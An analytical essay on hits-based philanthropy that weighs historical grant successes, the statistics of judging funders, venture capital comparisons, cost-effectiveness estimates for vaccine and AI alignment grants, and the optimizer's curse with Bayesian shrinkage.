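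The contraceptive pill is the best evidence that a single donor made a difference. Margaret Sanger, a birth control campaigner, had the idea, and Gregory Pincus, who studied hormones, had a research team. Wiblin and Harris write that the two couldn't proceed until Katharine McCormick gave them $40,000. Karnofsky cites Jonathan Eig's book *The Birth of the Pill*, which credits her with paying for all of the crucial early research. He thinks controversy kept governments and other funders away, which makes it less likely that someone else would have paid. McCormick was a biologist and a women's rights activist, so she understood both the science and the cause. But none of these accounts includes the odds she saw, and she doesn't seem to have funded the research as one bet among many.

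The March of Dimes also had a single aim, to fight polio. According to Coefficient Giving, the charity funded Jonas Salk despite scepticism among scientists, and his research led to the first effective vaccine. Coefficient Giving doesn't say how many other polio projects the charity supported, how they turned out, or whether somebody else would have funded Salk. Polio was a well-known problem, so the argument that the work was neglected has to rest on Salk's approach.

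Coefficient Giving made the Baker grant itself, unlike the other successes it cites. It made the first of several large grants in 2017, when Baker was having trouble finding lasting support for his machine-learning work. His laboratory later built two widely used tools, ProteinMPNN and RFdiffusion, and he shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Coefficient Giving claims only that its money helped. Baker was already eminent, so some of the credit for the prize presumably belongs to work that others funded. The benefits so far are also mostly scientific, and the vaccines and medicines that motivated the grant are harder to count. Still, Coefficient Giving has records of its other science grants from those years, so it could report how many there were and how many produced anything comparable. Nobody can easily do that for McCormick or the March of Dimes.

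### Counting the failures

A hit rate can't be calculated from four successes without knowing the number of attempts. Karnofsky acknowledged that survivorship bias might affect his examples, but added that they did not come from a huge pool, since each of these donors would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of the most prominent philanthropists interested in their issue. This limits the number of donors per issue, but not the number of grants each donor made. It also leaves out all the issues where the prominent donors achieved nothing and nobody wrote a casebook entry.

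The attempts matter because the funder's results depend on what share of them are hits. If a hit does 100 times as much good per dollar as a safe grant, it makes up for 99 failures of the same size, so the funder matches the safe option when 1% of its grants are hits. At a 10% hit rate the funder does ten times as much good as the safe option, and at 0.2% it does a fifth as much. The historical cases suggest that hits can be enormous, but they are consistent with all three hit rates. If the funder was responsible for only a tenth of the success, because others contributed or would have stepped in later, the hit is worth 10 safe grants and the break-even rate rises to 10%.

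In 2016 Peter Wildeford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, proposed adding up the good done by all the biggest hits of the ten largest foundations between 1975 and 2000, then dividing it by everything those foundations spent. If the result was about as good as giving cash directly to poor people, he would be fairly convinced that hits-based giving works, since most foundations weren't trying to do the most good possible. He offered $1,500, and later $2,000, to whoever answered the question to his satisfaction.

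A volunteer took the project on in March 2017, and Wildeford and a colleague worked out a more detailed design. They would score twenty large funders of foreign aid, including government agencies, from "evidence-backed" to "hits based", and choose five of each kind. From each funder's ten largest grants, they would pick two that looked likely to have had the highest impact and two that looked average, then rank all forty without knowing who had funded them. By August 2017 the project had stalled. Most foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and those that did usually started after 2000. Nobody seems to have finished the count since. The smaller design, with twenty grants of each kind, would have been too small to compare hit rates anyway, and deliberately including the likely best grants would have hidden how rare they were.

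In 2001 the National Academies reviewed the US Department of Energy's work on energy efficiency and fossil fuels since 1978. According to Grist's *Get rich quick*, the review covered 39 programmes, which cost $13 billion and returned an estimated $40 billion. Three of them, costing about $11 million together, produced nearly three-quarters of the benefit. The other 36 cost almost $13 billion and returned little more than $10 billion, so the portfolio would have lost money without those three.

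This is the pattern a hits-based funder expects, but the National Academies described the hits as relatively modest projects: better refrigerator compressors, electronic parts for fluorescent lamps and heat-resistant window glass. They also couldn't always separate the department's contribution from other people's. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that government standards ensured the whole country adopted the technology. A research funder without the support of such standards might have achieved much less with the same three inventions.

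Like Wildeford later, donors to the CGIAR, the network of international crop research centres founded in 1971, complained that earlier studies had picked out successes and ignored the cost of failures. Raitzer answered them in a 2003 study that compared only well-documented benefits with the cost of the entire system. The IAASTD, an international assessment of agricultural research, reports that the benefits exceeded everything the system had cost up to 2001. Raitzer's study gives five versions of the comparison, so that sceptical readers can choose how strict to be.

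Raitzer's count is the best available answer to the worry that the Green Revolution was just a lucky success, because it includes the cost of the failures. One flaw, which Raitzer acknowledges, is that the CGIAR partly inherited its successes. The largest benefits came from short-stemmed wheat and rice, and according to the FAO text, farmers were already growing both before the CGIAR was founded in 1971. Raitzer reduced the problem by also counting the money that some of the centres had spent since 1960. He thought the many benefits he had left out probably outweighed whatever he had overstated.

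### How many grants it takes to judge a funder

Even with good records, judging a hits-based funder by its results takes a long time. Suppose each grant independently has a 10% chance of being a hit. The chance that ten grants produce no hits is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The funder needs 29 grants for a 95% chance of at least one hit, or 59 if its true hit rate is 5%.

Comparing two funders is harder. Twenty finished grants from each are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% hit rate from a 10% one, and an evaluator would need about 435 from each. That figure assumes the usual standards for a statistical test, which allow a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. A funder that made 20 speculative grants a year would need almost 22 years to reach 435, and the last ones would still need time to succeed or fail. For years, then, an evaluator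 can't reliably tell whether a funder's results reflect skill or luck.

Larger differences in hit rate take fewer grants to detect. An evaluator could distinguish a funder with a 10% hit rate from one with a 2% hit rate after about 138 grants each. A long run without a hit is also evidence against a claimed hit rate, since a funder with a true rate of 10% would go 44 grants without a hit only about 1% of the time. Outsiders can make these checks if a funder states its expected hit rate in advance. Otherwise, the funder can explain away any number of failures by saying it expected most grants to fail.

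In practice, hits vary in size and not everyone can recognise them, although the reasoning so far assumes otherwise. If 5% of a funder's grants are hits worth 200 units each, it averages 10 units per grant, twice as much as a funder with 10% hits worth 50 units each. Counting hits would wrongly rank the second funder higher. Measuring the value of each hit would eventually give the right ranking, but one enormous success could decide the comparison, so the evaluator would need even more grants.

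### Where the venture capital analogy breaks down

Karnofsky compared hits-based giving to venture capital, and Coefficient Giving now argues that the approach probably suits philanthropy even better, because philanthropists can wait decades and don't need a financial return. The analogy supports the claim that a portfolio with many failures can do well, but it is less helpful for deciding what a funder should do to achieve that.

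An investor can lose no more than the amount invested, but a grant can do damage far beyond its cost. The venture firm Sequoia put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and that investment was worth over $4 billion by the time Sequoia sold it in 2005. If Google had failed, Sequoia would have lost $12.5 million. A failed grant, however, can set back a policy campaign or speed up a dangerous technology. Critics say Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI did the latter. If 10% of a funder's grants do 100 units of good each and the rest do nothing, the average is 10. If another 5% do 100 units of harm each, the average falls to 5, and at 10% it falls to zero. Counting only the successes would not distinguish these portfolios. Karnofsky told staff to consider the worst plausible case, but venture capital data can't help them estimate how often it happens.

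Investors can reinvest the money they make from successes. A philanthropic hit can do enough good to make up for the failures, but it returns no money to the funder, so the budget runs down at the same speed whether the grants succeed or not.

Perhaps the biggest difference is what investors do after the first cheque. Kerr and colleagues describe a venture firm as running a series of tests rather than holding a collection of risky shares. In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000. Its expected value is $100, so it isn't worth funding. Now suppose the investor can run a test first, which has a one in ten chance of a good result. After a good result, the project has a 10% chance of success, so it is worth $1,000 and still costs $110. After a bad result, the investor stops there. The test adds $89 of expected value (a tenth of $890), so it is worth running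 if it costs less than that.

Venture firms need such tests because they are bad at predicting which companies will succeed. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one successful firm gave companies when they first invested. The scores cover only companies the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless ones. But among the funded companies, the scores had a correlation of only 0.1 with eventual returns. The partners therefore released money in stages, replaced managers, and abandoned companies that disappointed them. They often brought in new investors at each round so that an outsider would judge what the company was worth.

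This challenges the version of hits-based giving that Karnofsky set out in 2016, which relied on an informed enthusiast and attached few conditions to the money. Venture capital supports his tolerance of failure, but venture capitalists invest in a way that is closer to Project Tailwind's staged grants. A philanthropist who also funds in stages still has no share price to go by. When new investors pay more for a company's shares, they risk their own money on the judgment that the company has improved. The nearest equivalent in philanthropy is another funder's decision to support the grantee, which is a weaker signal.

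Investors have also moved towards projects that they can test easily. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as early experiments became cheaper, venture capitalists gave small sums to more start-ups and abandoned more of them. The share of innovation in complex technologies, where a first experiment costs more and reveals less, fell. For example, venture firms briefly invested heavily in solar power and biofuels, but mostly withdrew after learning that proving a technology meant building a large plant.

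Karnofsky could fairly reply that philanthropists can fill this gap, and are freer to do so than investors. But investors avoid these projects because early results reveal little about whether they will work, and philanthropists will have the same trouble. Biotechnology has escaped this problem. Drug development is also slow and expensive, but venture capitalists kept funding it because a small company can show that a drug's chance of success has risen from 0.1% to 5%, then sell it to a pharmaceutical firm. Kerr and colleagues attribute this to science that the buyer can verify and patents that protect the seller.

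## How cost-effectiveness is estimated, for vaccines and for alignment research

Cost-effectiveness is probably easier to estimate for medical research than for any other kind of speculative research. Many drugs and vaccines have gone through the same sequence of trials, so a funder can look up how often candidates succeed at each stage, and health agencies estimate how much illness each disease causes. Alignment funders have no such records, but they can use the same arithmetic. Working through a vaccine example first makes it easier to see which numbers they would have to guess.

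### The arithmetic of a vaccine grant

To estimate the good a research grant does per dollar, an analyst multiplies five numbers and divides by the cost:

*yearly burden × share a success would remove × years brought forward × probability of success × share of credit ÷ cost*

The yearly burden of a disease is the number of healthy years of life people lose to it each year. It includes the years lost to early death and a fraction of the years spent ill, with a larger fraction for more severe illness. *Guide to Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations for Global Health and Wellbeing* (Hickman, 2025), which explains how Open Philanthropy's staff make these estimates, gives a fraction of 0.6% for a mild cold and around 50% for late-stage cancer.

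Suppose a disease causes the loss of 10 million healthy years of life annually, and a team asks for $10 million towards a vaccine programme that will cost $50 million in total.

| Step | Assumption | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly burden | 10 million healthy years | 10 million a year |
| Share a working vaccine would remove | 30% | 3 million a year |
| Years brought forward | 5 | 15 million |
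| Probability of success | 10% | 1.5 million |
| Share of credit | 20%, the grant's share of the cost | 300,000 |
| Cost | $10 million | one healthy year per $33 |

A vaccine can keep working indefinitely, but the estimate counts only five years of benefit. Assuming somebody would eventually have developed the vaccine anyway, the grant is credited only with the time it saves. Hickman uses five years as the default, with less for crowded fields and more for neglected ones. Some diseases are much more neglected than others. Coefficient Giving's *A Quantitative Approach to Vaccine Funding* (2025) compares diseases by how much harm they do and how much research money they attract, and finds that some major killers attract very little.

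Open Philanthropy calls the exact number of years highly debatable, and most of its estimates for research and development use between two and seven. In the example, assuming two years would raise the cost to $83 per healthy year, and assuming seven would lower it to $24. Coefficient Giving's limit is about $50, so the decision could depend on the number of years assumed, which nobody will ever observe.

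Hurford and Davis estimated the cost-effectiveness of vaccine research to learn where such estimates go wrong, and became far more wary of taking them literally. They think that dividing an estimate by ten, as many people do to be conservative, isn't enough.

### The common unit and the bar

A price per healthy year lets a funder compare two health grants, but not a health grant with one that raises incomes. Coefficient Giving therefore converts both into its own unit, the Coefficient Giving dollar, which is the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A rise in income is worth

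*$50,000 × ln((income + gain) ÷ income)*

in this unit. Because of the logarithm, a 1% rise is worth the same to everyone, and $1 is worth about 100 units to someone who earns $500 a year.

The funder values a healthy year at about $100,000. It values doubling one person's income for a year at $50,000 × ln 2, or about $35,000, so a healthy year is worth about three years of doubled income. Most studies find that people would trade between six months and ten years of income for a healthy year, or $25,000 to $500,000. Staff also give more weight to each year of life lost when a ten-year-old dies than when a seventy-year-old dies. They base these weights on GiveWell's, which draw partly on a survey of people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya.

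A grant's social return is its value in this unit divided by its cost. The vaccine grant costs $10 million and produces 300,000 healthy years, worth $30 billion. Its return is therefore 3,000, above the bar of slightly over 2,000.

If the funder valued a healthy year at $25,000 instead, the vaccine's return would fall to 750. The returns of the funder's other health grants would also fall to a quarter, so the health grants would keep the same order and only their comparison with income grants would change. An error in a number that every grant shares distorts a ranking much less than an error in a number specific to one grant.

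The bar should equal the good that the funder's last dollar will do, because any weaker grant takes money from a better one. It falls when the funder has more money to give and rises when staff find better opportunities. In 2015 Open Philanthropy based its bar on cash gifts to very poor people, which it counted as roughly a 100-fold return. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, guessed that money saved for later would do more good than such gifts, and more even than GiveWell's recommended charities. He described four ways this could happen, including a sudden need for billions of dollars to reduce risks from AI or pandemics. If each had an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar five times as good as those charities, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. He had very low confidence in his guess and found the new benchmark of little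 use for deciding on particular grants, because too much depended on questions he couldn't settle. The current bar is about twenty times the 2015 bar.

### A tuberculosis trial and a lead scanner

Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* includes simplified versions of calculations behind real grants. One was a $320,000 grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an extra treatment for tuberculosis.

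Staff projected that 5.5 million people would be in treatment for the relevant kind of tuberculosis when a final trial finished, which they assumed would take eight years. They expected 60% of those patients, or 3.3 million, to take the drug if it worked. About 6% of treated patients die, and staff guessed that a successful drug would cut that by a tenth, or 0.6 percentage points. That would prevent about 19,900 deaths a year and, at 27 healthy years per death, add about 539,500 healthy years annually, worth $54 billion.

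The staff assumed that the grant would bring this forward by one year and that the remaining trials had a 40% chance of success. They divided the expected benefit by $7 million, the estimated cost of all remaining research and rollout. This credits the grant with about 4.5% of the benefit, matching its share of the cost. The return is $54 billion × 0.4 ÷ $7 million, or about 3,000.

More than a year later, the staff would have lowered the probability of success to about 30%, raised the speed-up from one year to three, and allowed 18 years for widespread use of the drug instead of eight. Open Philanthropy says the net effect would be a higher return but doesn't give the new figure. Using the new inputs and extending the original assumption that cases fall by 2% a year for ten more years gives a return of about 5,500. The estimate nearly doubles because the staff changed their minds about the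 speed-up, which a trial can't measure.

Another grant, of about $350,000, helped validate a handheld scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated a return of 6,500. They gave the scanner a 50% chance of becoming a recognised testing method, expected countries with 20% of the burden to adopt it, and assigned its developers 10% of the credit for what regulators then achieved. The estimate stayed above 2,000 when staff moved any single input from its best guess to the pessimistic end of its range.

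This check is weaker than it sounds, because several inputs can be wrong at once. If countries with only 10% of the burden adopt the scanner and its developers deserve 5% of the credit, both within the staff's ranges, the return falls to about 1,600. The estimate could also be too low, because staff assumed that paint accounts for 5% of lead exposure, the lowest figure in their range. A figure of 20% would quadruple the return.

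Open Philanthropy has checked its staff's probability estimates against results. Hickman reports that in a review of about 1,000 predictions, events that staff gave a 40% chance happened about 35% of the time. This is good evidence that staff can estimate probabilities of success reasonably well. The review doesn't test their estimates of the speed-up or the share of credit, because nobody can observe when the drug would have arrived without the grant.

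### How far the guide reaches

Hickman's guide covers global health and wellbeing, including scientific research and public health policy, but not AI. Within that area, the farm animal welfare team uses a different bar and its own weights for suffering. Coefficient Giving says "similar principles" apply across all its work, but the figures it gives concern health and incomes. It may skip the full calculation for grants that are very small or hard to model. For goals such as preventing a catastrophe, it mostly ranks grants against one another.

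Coefficient Giving also argues for using one bar across all its funds, so that it can move money between causes until the last dollar spent on each does the same amount of good. To apply that bar to AI safety, it would have to value a reduction in the risk of catastrophe in the same unit as a year of healthy life. Its explanation of the bar doesn't include this conversion, so an outsider can't check whether an alignment grant clears the bar of 2,000.

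### Problems of unknown difficulty

An alignment funder doesn't know how much work the problem needs. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed a method for this situation. *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* assumes that a problem is completely solved once total spending reaches an unknown threshold. In the version he used for rough estimates, each doubling of total spending is equally likely to reach the threshold, up to some limit.

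Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, then asked what one more dollar achieves. If the field is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, the extra dollar brings it forward by 1/R of a year. If the solution is worth B dollars a year, the gain is B/R. Averaging over the years in which the solution might arrive gives approximately

*good per dollar = p × B ÷ (R × ln(y/z))*

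where R is now current yearly spending, z is total spending so far, y is a much larger total, and p is the probability of a solution by the time spending reaches y. The growth rate of spending cancels out. Faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also means that one dollar is a smaller share of each later year's work.

Cotton-Barratt applied the formula to nuclear fusion, assuming yearly spending of $5 billion, benefits of $1,000 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Since ln 100 is about 4.6, each extra dollar yields 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22 in benefits.

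If success might take a thousandfold increase, the answer only falls to about $14, because it depends on the logarithm of the increase. If the benefit is a tenth as large, the answer falls to about $2. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the difficulty of a problem usually matters less than its scale or how much others already spend on it, unless the problem may be impossible or certainly can't be solved soon. He thought his modelling assumptions would usually add an error of no more than a factor of two or three. Errors in the inputs are separate, and for a speculative field they can be far larger.

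Max Dalton applied these techniques to vaccines and treatments for neglected diseases. According to Cotton-Barratt, the estimates suggested that carefully targeted research could beat the best direct health programmes. Hurford and Davis were less hopeful, concluding that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, may be very hard to beat.

The fusion formula doesn't apply directly to alignment because it assumes that a late solution still brings benefits every year afterwards. Cotton-Barratt noted that some problems don't fit this assumption, such as breaking a cipher to read a single message. Alignment research resembles the cipher if its main purpose is to prevent a catastrophe, because the solution has to arrive before the dangerous systems do.

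The same assumption about difficulty can still produce an estimate. Each extra dollar raises the chance of a solution in time by p ÷ (Z × ln(y/z)), where z is spending so far, Z is total spending by the deadline, and p is the chance of success by the time spending reaches y. Suppose, for illustration, that the field has spent $1 billion, will have spent $5 billion when dangerous systems arrive, and would have a 50% chance of success by $100 billion. An extra $100 million then raises the chance of a timely solution by 0.22 percentage points. If lacking a solution adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the extra money reduces that risk by about 0.02 points, at a cost of $46 million per 0.01-point reduction.

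A funder who thinks the limit is $1 trillion rather than $100 billion gets an estimate of $69 million. A funder who thinks that lacking a solution adds only one point of risk gets $460 million, as does one who expects the field to spend $50 billion before the deadline. Alignment researchers disagree by at least this much about the danger, and their work on solutions doesn't resolve that disagreement. The model also leaves out partial progress, which could be most of what alignment research produces.

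### Counting research years instead of outcomes

An analyst can avoid guessing at difficulty and danger by estimating only how much research a grant will produce. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published models of this kind in 2023. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years, each equal to a full year's work by a machine-learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making systems resist deliberately misleading inputs).

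The Center weights work by role, counting a professor as ten scientists and an engineer or doctoral student as a tenth of one. For each participant, it multiplies together research time, topic relevance, productivity, a discount for later work and the probability of staying in the field, and sums the result over 60 years. It then multiplies that sum by the participant's ability and role weight. The benefit is the difference between this total with and without the programme.

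Its simplest example is an imaginary programme that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each student has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist, who would then work for 58 years on robustness instead of something irrelevant to safety. The expected gain is 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, or 11.6 for the group, which is 58 per $1 million.

The Center then modelled four more realistic programmes: the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day course with scholarships for high-school students; MLSS, the Center's own discontinued summer course for undergraduates; a student group at a top university; and small research stipends for undergraduates. For comparison, it also estimated the value of paying a talented scientist for one year, or a doctoral student for five, to work on trojans (hidden behaviours planted in a model).

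The estimates for the comparison grants depend heavily on the assumed ability of the funded scientist. The Center assumed that this scientist would be ten times as able as the average researcher and that the topic was ten times as relevant as robustness. Together, these assumptions make one year of work worth 100 research years, which small adjustments for productivity and timing reduce to 84. If the funder can only pick people of average ability, the ability figure falls from ten to one. The estimates for the student programmes don't use this figure, so they stay the same.

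| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million, as published | With average ability for funded researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 340 | 340 |
| One scientist for a year | $500,000 | 170 | 17 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 140 | 140 |
| One doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 35 | 3.5 |
| MLSS | $330,000 | 19 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 4.7 | 4.7 |

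The scientist drops from second to fourth in the ranking, roughly level with a course that the Center had abandoned, and the doctoral student drops from fourth to last. A funder deciding whether to pay researchers directly or recruit students would get opposite advice about the student group depending on how well the funder thinks it can spot talent.

The four student programmes ranked in the same order at every stage of the Center's model, with stipends first, the student group second, MLSS third and Atlas last. The Center built the model by adding career prospects, then ability and relevance, then productivity, the chance of leaving the field and the discount for later work. The estimates changed greatly as it did so. For example, the last stage cut the figure for stipends from 18,000 to 340. Most of the late adjustments affect all four programmes similarly, just as the value of a healthy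 year affects all health grants.

Even this order can change with the discount rate applied to later research. The Center treated research next year as 20% less valuable than research now, on the grounds that early work shapes a young field. At very high discount rates the student group ranks first, because it includes doctoral students who will soon be doing research. At very low rates it ties for last among the student programmes. At a 20% rate, work done five years from now keeps about a third of its value. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years might use 50%, and the same work would keep 3%. That funder should choose scientists who can start now, even ones of ordinary ability, more often than the 2023 figures suggest.

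The Center warned that most of its assumptions were second-hand guesses made after "a short moment of thought" and later adjusted for consistency. The Atlas organisers were too busy to discuss the figures for their programme, and the Center said it had leaned towards optimism where it was deeply uncertain about other organisations' programmes. It also published its code. One reader reported that the code set ability to one everywhere and asked where the figure of ten came from.

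Relevance is the harder problem. The Center calculated that switching between two plausible views about which topics matter could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. An alignment funder mostly needs to know which research will help, but the model requires that judgement as an input. A funder who already has a view about a topic can use the model to estimate how many people a programme may move into it and at what cost.

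### The price of a small cut in risk

Some funders have tried to set a price for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster). In November 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher in the effective altruism movement, said he was comfortable paying $100 million for work that reliably cut the risk by about that much, and leaned towards $300 million for urgent work. He called these thoughts "very fragile".

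*My cost effectiveness unit*, a LessWrong post that quotes Zhang and uses 2026 dollars, also cites an Open Philanthropy estimate from around 2020. Open Philanthropy thought that large-scale work against biological catastrophes would cost at most $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. This is about 70 to 200 times Zhang's figures, but the two don't really conflict, because Open Philanthropy meant its estimate as a weak lower bound on the cost-effectiveness it could achieve.

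Counting only the eight billion people alive today, cutting the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. If each has 30 healthy years left, Zhang's $100 million buys healthy years at about $4 each, a return of roughly 24,000 on Coefficient Giving's scale. If the same cut costs $20 billion, the return is about 120. A funder can use this calculation only with an estimate of how much a particular grant reduces the risk.

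*My cost effectiveness unit* tries to supply such estimates. The writer, who advises donors, measures everything by the percentage improvement in the expected value of the future. If the chance of an AI takeover is 40%, and a takeover would leave a future worth nothing, then cutting that chance by one percentage point raises the chance of a good future from 60% to 61%, an improvement of about 1.7%. A grant scores 1 if it buys improvements at a rate of 1% per $5 billion.

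The post works through several donations this way, using a mixture of real beliefs and placeholder numbers. Suppose AI safety non-profits spend $1 billion a year, cut the chance of AI takeover by 0.8 percentage points, and make a future without takeover 0.6% better. Altogether they improve the future by about 2%, which gives the average dollar a score of 10. But the writer guesses that 1% more funding would add only 0.1% more value, because extra money goes to weaker people and projects. An extra dollar therefore scores only 1, and this tenfold difference depends on a guess about diminishing returns that no one has measured.

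The same method gives a $50 million political committee for AI safety a score of 5. This assumes a 0.1% chance that the committee makes the US government permanently "great on AI safety", and that this would cut the chance of takeover by 30 percentage points. If the chance of success is 0.01%, the committee scores 0.5 and falls below the non-profits. The committee's 5 isn't directly comparable with the non-profits' 1, because 5 is an average over the committee's whole budget and 1 is the value of an extra dollar. The writer warns that the average value per dollar is generally 1.5 to 50 times the value of an extra dollar.

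Cost-effectiveness estimates for political spending and for research share hardly any inputs, so a funder comparing the two can't rely on errors to cancel, as they partly did in comparisons among the Center for AI Safety's student programmes.

### How much better a grant has to look

The writer also gives a way to judge whether a difference between two estimates is meaningful. Suppose an estimate is the product of n independent inputs, each with a 50% chance of lying within a factor of q of its best guess. The product then has a 50% chance of lying within a factor of q^√n. Four inputs that are each good to within a factor of 1.3 give an estimate good to within a factor of 1.7. For the ratio of two such estimates, the factor is about 2.1. If one grant looks 2.1 times as good as another, it has a 75% chance of really being better.

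Inputs in alignment estimates are rarely that accurate. If each of the four is accurate only to within a factor of 3, the estimate is accurate to within a factor of 9, and a grant has to look about 22 times as good as its rival for the same 75% confidence. By that standard, the Center's estimate that stipends are 2.4 times as cost-effective as the student group is weak evidence that they are better, while the 72-fold gap between stipends and the Atlas Fellowship is probably real. The calculation treats errors as independent, so the required ratio is too high for programmes that share inputs. The ratio is too low in another respect, because the calculation doesn't correct for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest estimate in a list to be too high.

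According to a reply to the post, the climate team at Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises entrepreneurs on giving, deals with this by comparing interventions that share the same uncertainties, without converting them into a universal unit. This works for comparing two grants to train alignment researchers. It works less well for comparing a grant to study how models represent concepts with one to test whether models deceive their users, because the main uncertainty is which approach will matter.

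Even in global health, GiveWell uses its cost-effectiveness estimates mainly to decide whether a programme is above its bar, and doesn't rely on them to distinguish between programmes that are. New research recently led it to estimate that GiveDirectly's cash transfers were three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. If an estimate for a simple and heavily studied programme can change that much, an alignment funder should expect much larger errors.

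Few people have tried to evaluate AI safety organisations the way GiveWell evaluates charities. *GiveWell for AI safety* describes one attempt, made for Manifund, a platform that funds charitable projects. The writer had spent about 20 hours on it and expected to reach quite different conclusions after 100 hours of thought.

More hours might not help if the most knowledgeable people disagree about what research is worth. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, asked six researchers familiar with the field to value pieces of research by comparing them in pairs. According to the same reply to *My cost effectiveness unit*, their preferences were inconsistent and they disagreed widely, so a funder's ranking could depend on which of the six it asked.

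## How uncertain estimates mislead, and how to correct them

A funder that backs the proposals with the highest cost-effectiveness estimates will usually do less good than it estimated, even if its analysts guess too low as often as too high. Proposals can rank highly because they are good or because somebody overestimated them, so the top of the list contains a disproportionate share of overestimates. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave the effect its name.

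### The highest estimate is usually too high

James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University used an example with three options that are all truly worth zero. An analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 1 of the truth. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who picks it should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The average rises to 1.54 with ten options and 2.51 with 100. A funder should therefore discount its favourite proposal more when it has considered more proposals.

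The effect weakens when the options really differ. In Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper, if the best of three options is truly better than the second by 1, the analyst picks it 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. A simulation error had led them to publish 0.22 originally. At a gap of 2, the disappointment is 0.21, about four times the figure they originally published for that gap.

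If every estimate is equally reliable, the highest one is still the best choice, even though the funder gets less than it hoped for. The curse can still lead the funder to approve grants that don't deserve the money, because the true value of a grant estimated slightly above the bar is probably below it if most proposals are worse. When a funder chooses proposals for their high estimates, those estimates tend to be too high. Coefficient Giving says uncertainty doesn't always mean that a grant's true value is lower than the estimate, which is correct for a proposal picked at random.

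The curse also changes which grant looks best when some estimates are much rougher than others, because rough estimates are more likely to be extreme. A 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu, cited by a commenter in the online discussion *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions*, shows that the top performer can predictably be the wrong choice in such cases. Research funders face this problem whenever they compare a well-studied project with a speculative one.

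### Karnofsky's correction

Karnofsky had made a closely related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who accepted a rough formula's result as long as it seemed equally likely to be too low or too high. Such a donor could ruin a $1,000 suit to save a drowning child, but would have to let the child drown after making a wild guess that spending the $1,000 on medical research would save two lives. Charities would also have no reason to disclose their weaknesses to such donors, who would not penalise a vague case.

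Karnofsky compared a new restaurant that has three reviews averaging 5 stars with an older one that has 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. The beer-ranking site BeerAdvocate handles this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. The same rule would give the new restaurant about 4.0 and the old one about 4.7. Karnofsky noted that the number ten is a judgment call, and he believed the site's rankings had changed dramatically when it lowered the number.

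A funder can do the same with grants if it has a prior, meaning a view of how good such grants usually are and how much they vary. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for Karnofsky's post. If both the prior and the error follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, the best estimate is an average of the two, weighted by precision, which is 1 divided by the square of the standard deviation:

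*corrected value = (prior mean × prior precision + estimate × estimate precision) ÷ (prior precision + estimate precision)*

Suppose grants are worth 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so the prior's precision is 1. An analyst estimates that grant A is worth 3, with an error of 0.5. The precision of that estimate is 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4, so the corrected value is (1 × 1 + 3 × 4) ÷ 5 = 2.6. The analyst estimates that grant B is worth 20, with an error of 10 and so a precision of 0.01. Its corrected value is (1 × 1 + 20 × 0.01) ÷ 1.01, or about 1.2. The original estimate for grant B was almost seven times the estimate for grant A, but its corrected value is less than half of grant A's.

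Some donors noticed that their estimates looked too high and multiplied them by 10% or 20% to be safe. Karnofsky objected that nobody had checked whether such discounts matched the size of the error. Dividing both estimates by ten would still leave grant B almost seven times as good as grant A. The rougher estimate needs a larger correction.

Karnofsky also applied the formula to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. A simple expected value calculation favors paying, because a large enough threatened harm outweighs any small probability. Karnofsky assumed a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a claimed value of X, and an error also equal to X. The corrected value is then X ÷ (X² + 1). A claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so above 1, a larger threat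 gives you less reason to pay.

### How the answer depends on the spread of payoffs

Grant B lost because of the shape of the prior. On a normal curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1, a grant worth 20 is 19 standard deviations above average, so in practice no such grant would exist, and the formula treats nearly all of the estimate of 20 as error. A hits-based funder believes that such grants do exist and that the purpose of funding is to find them.

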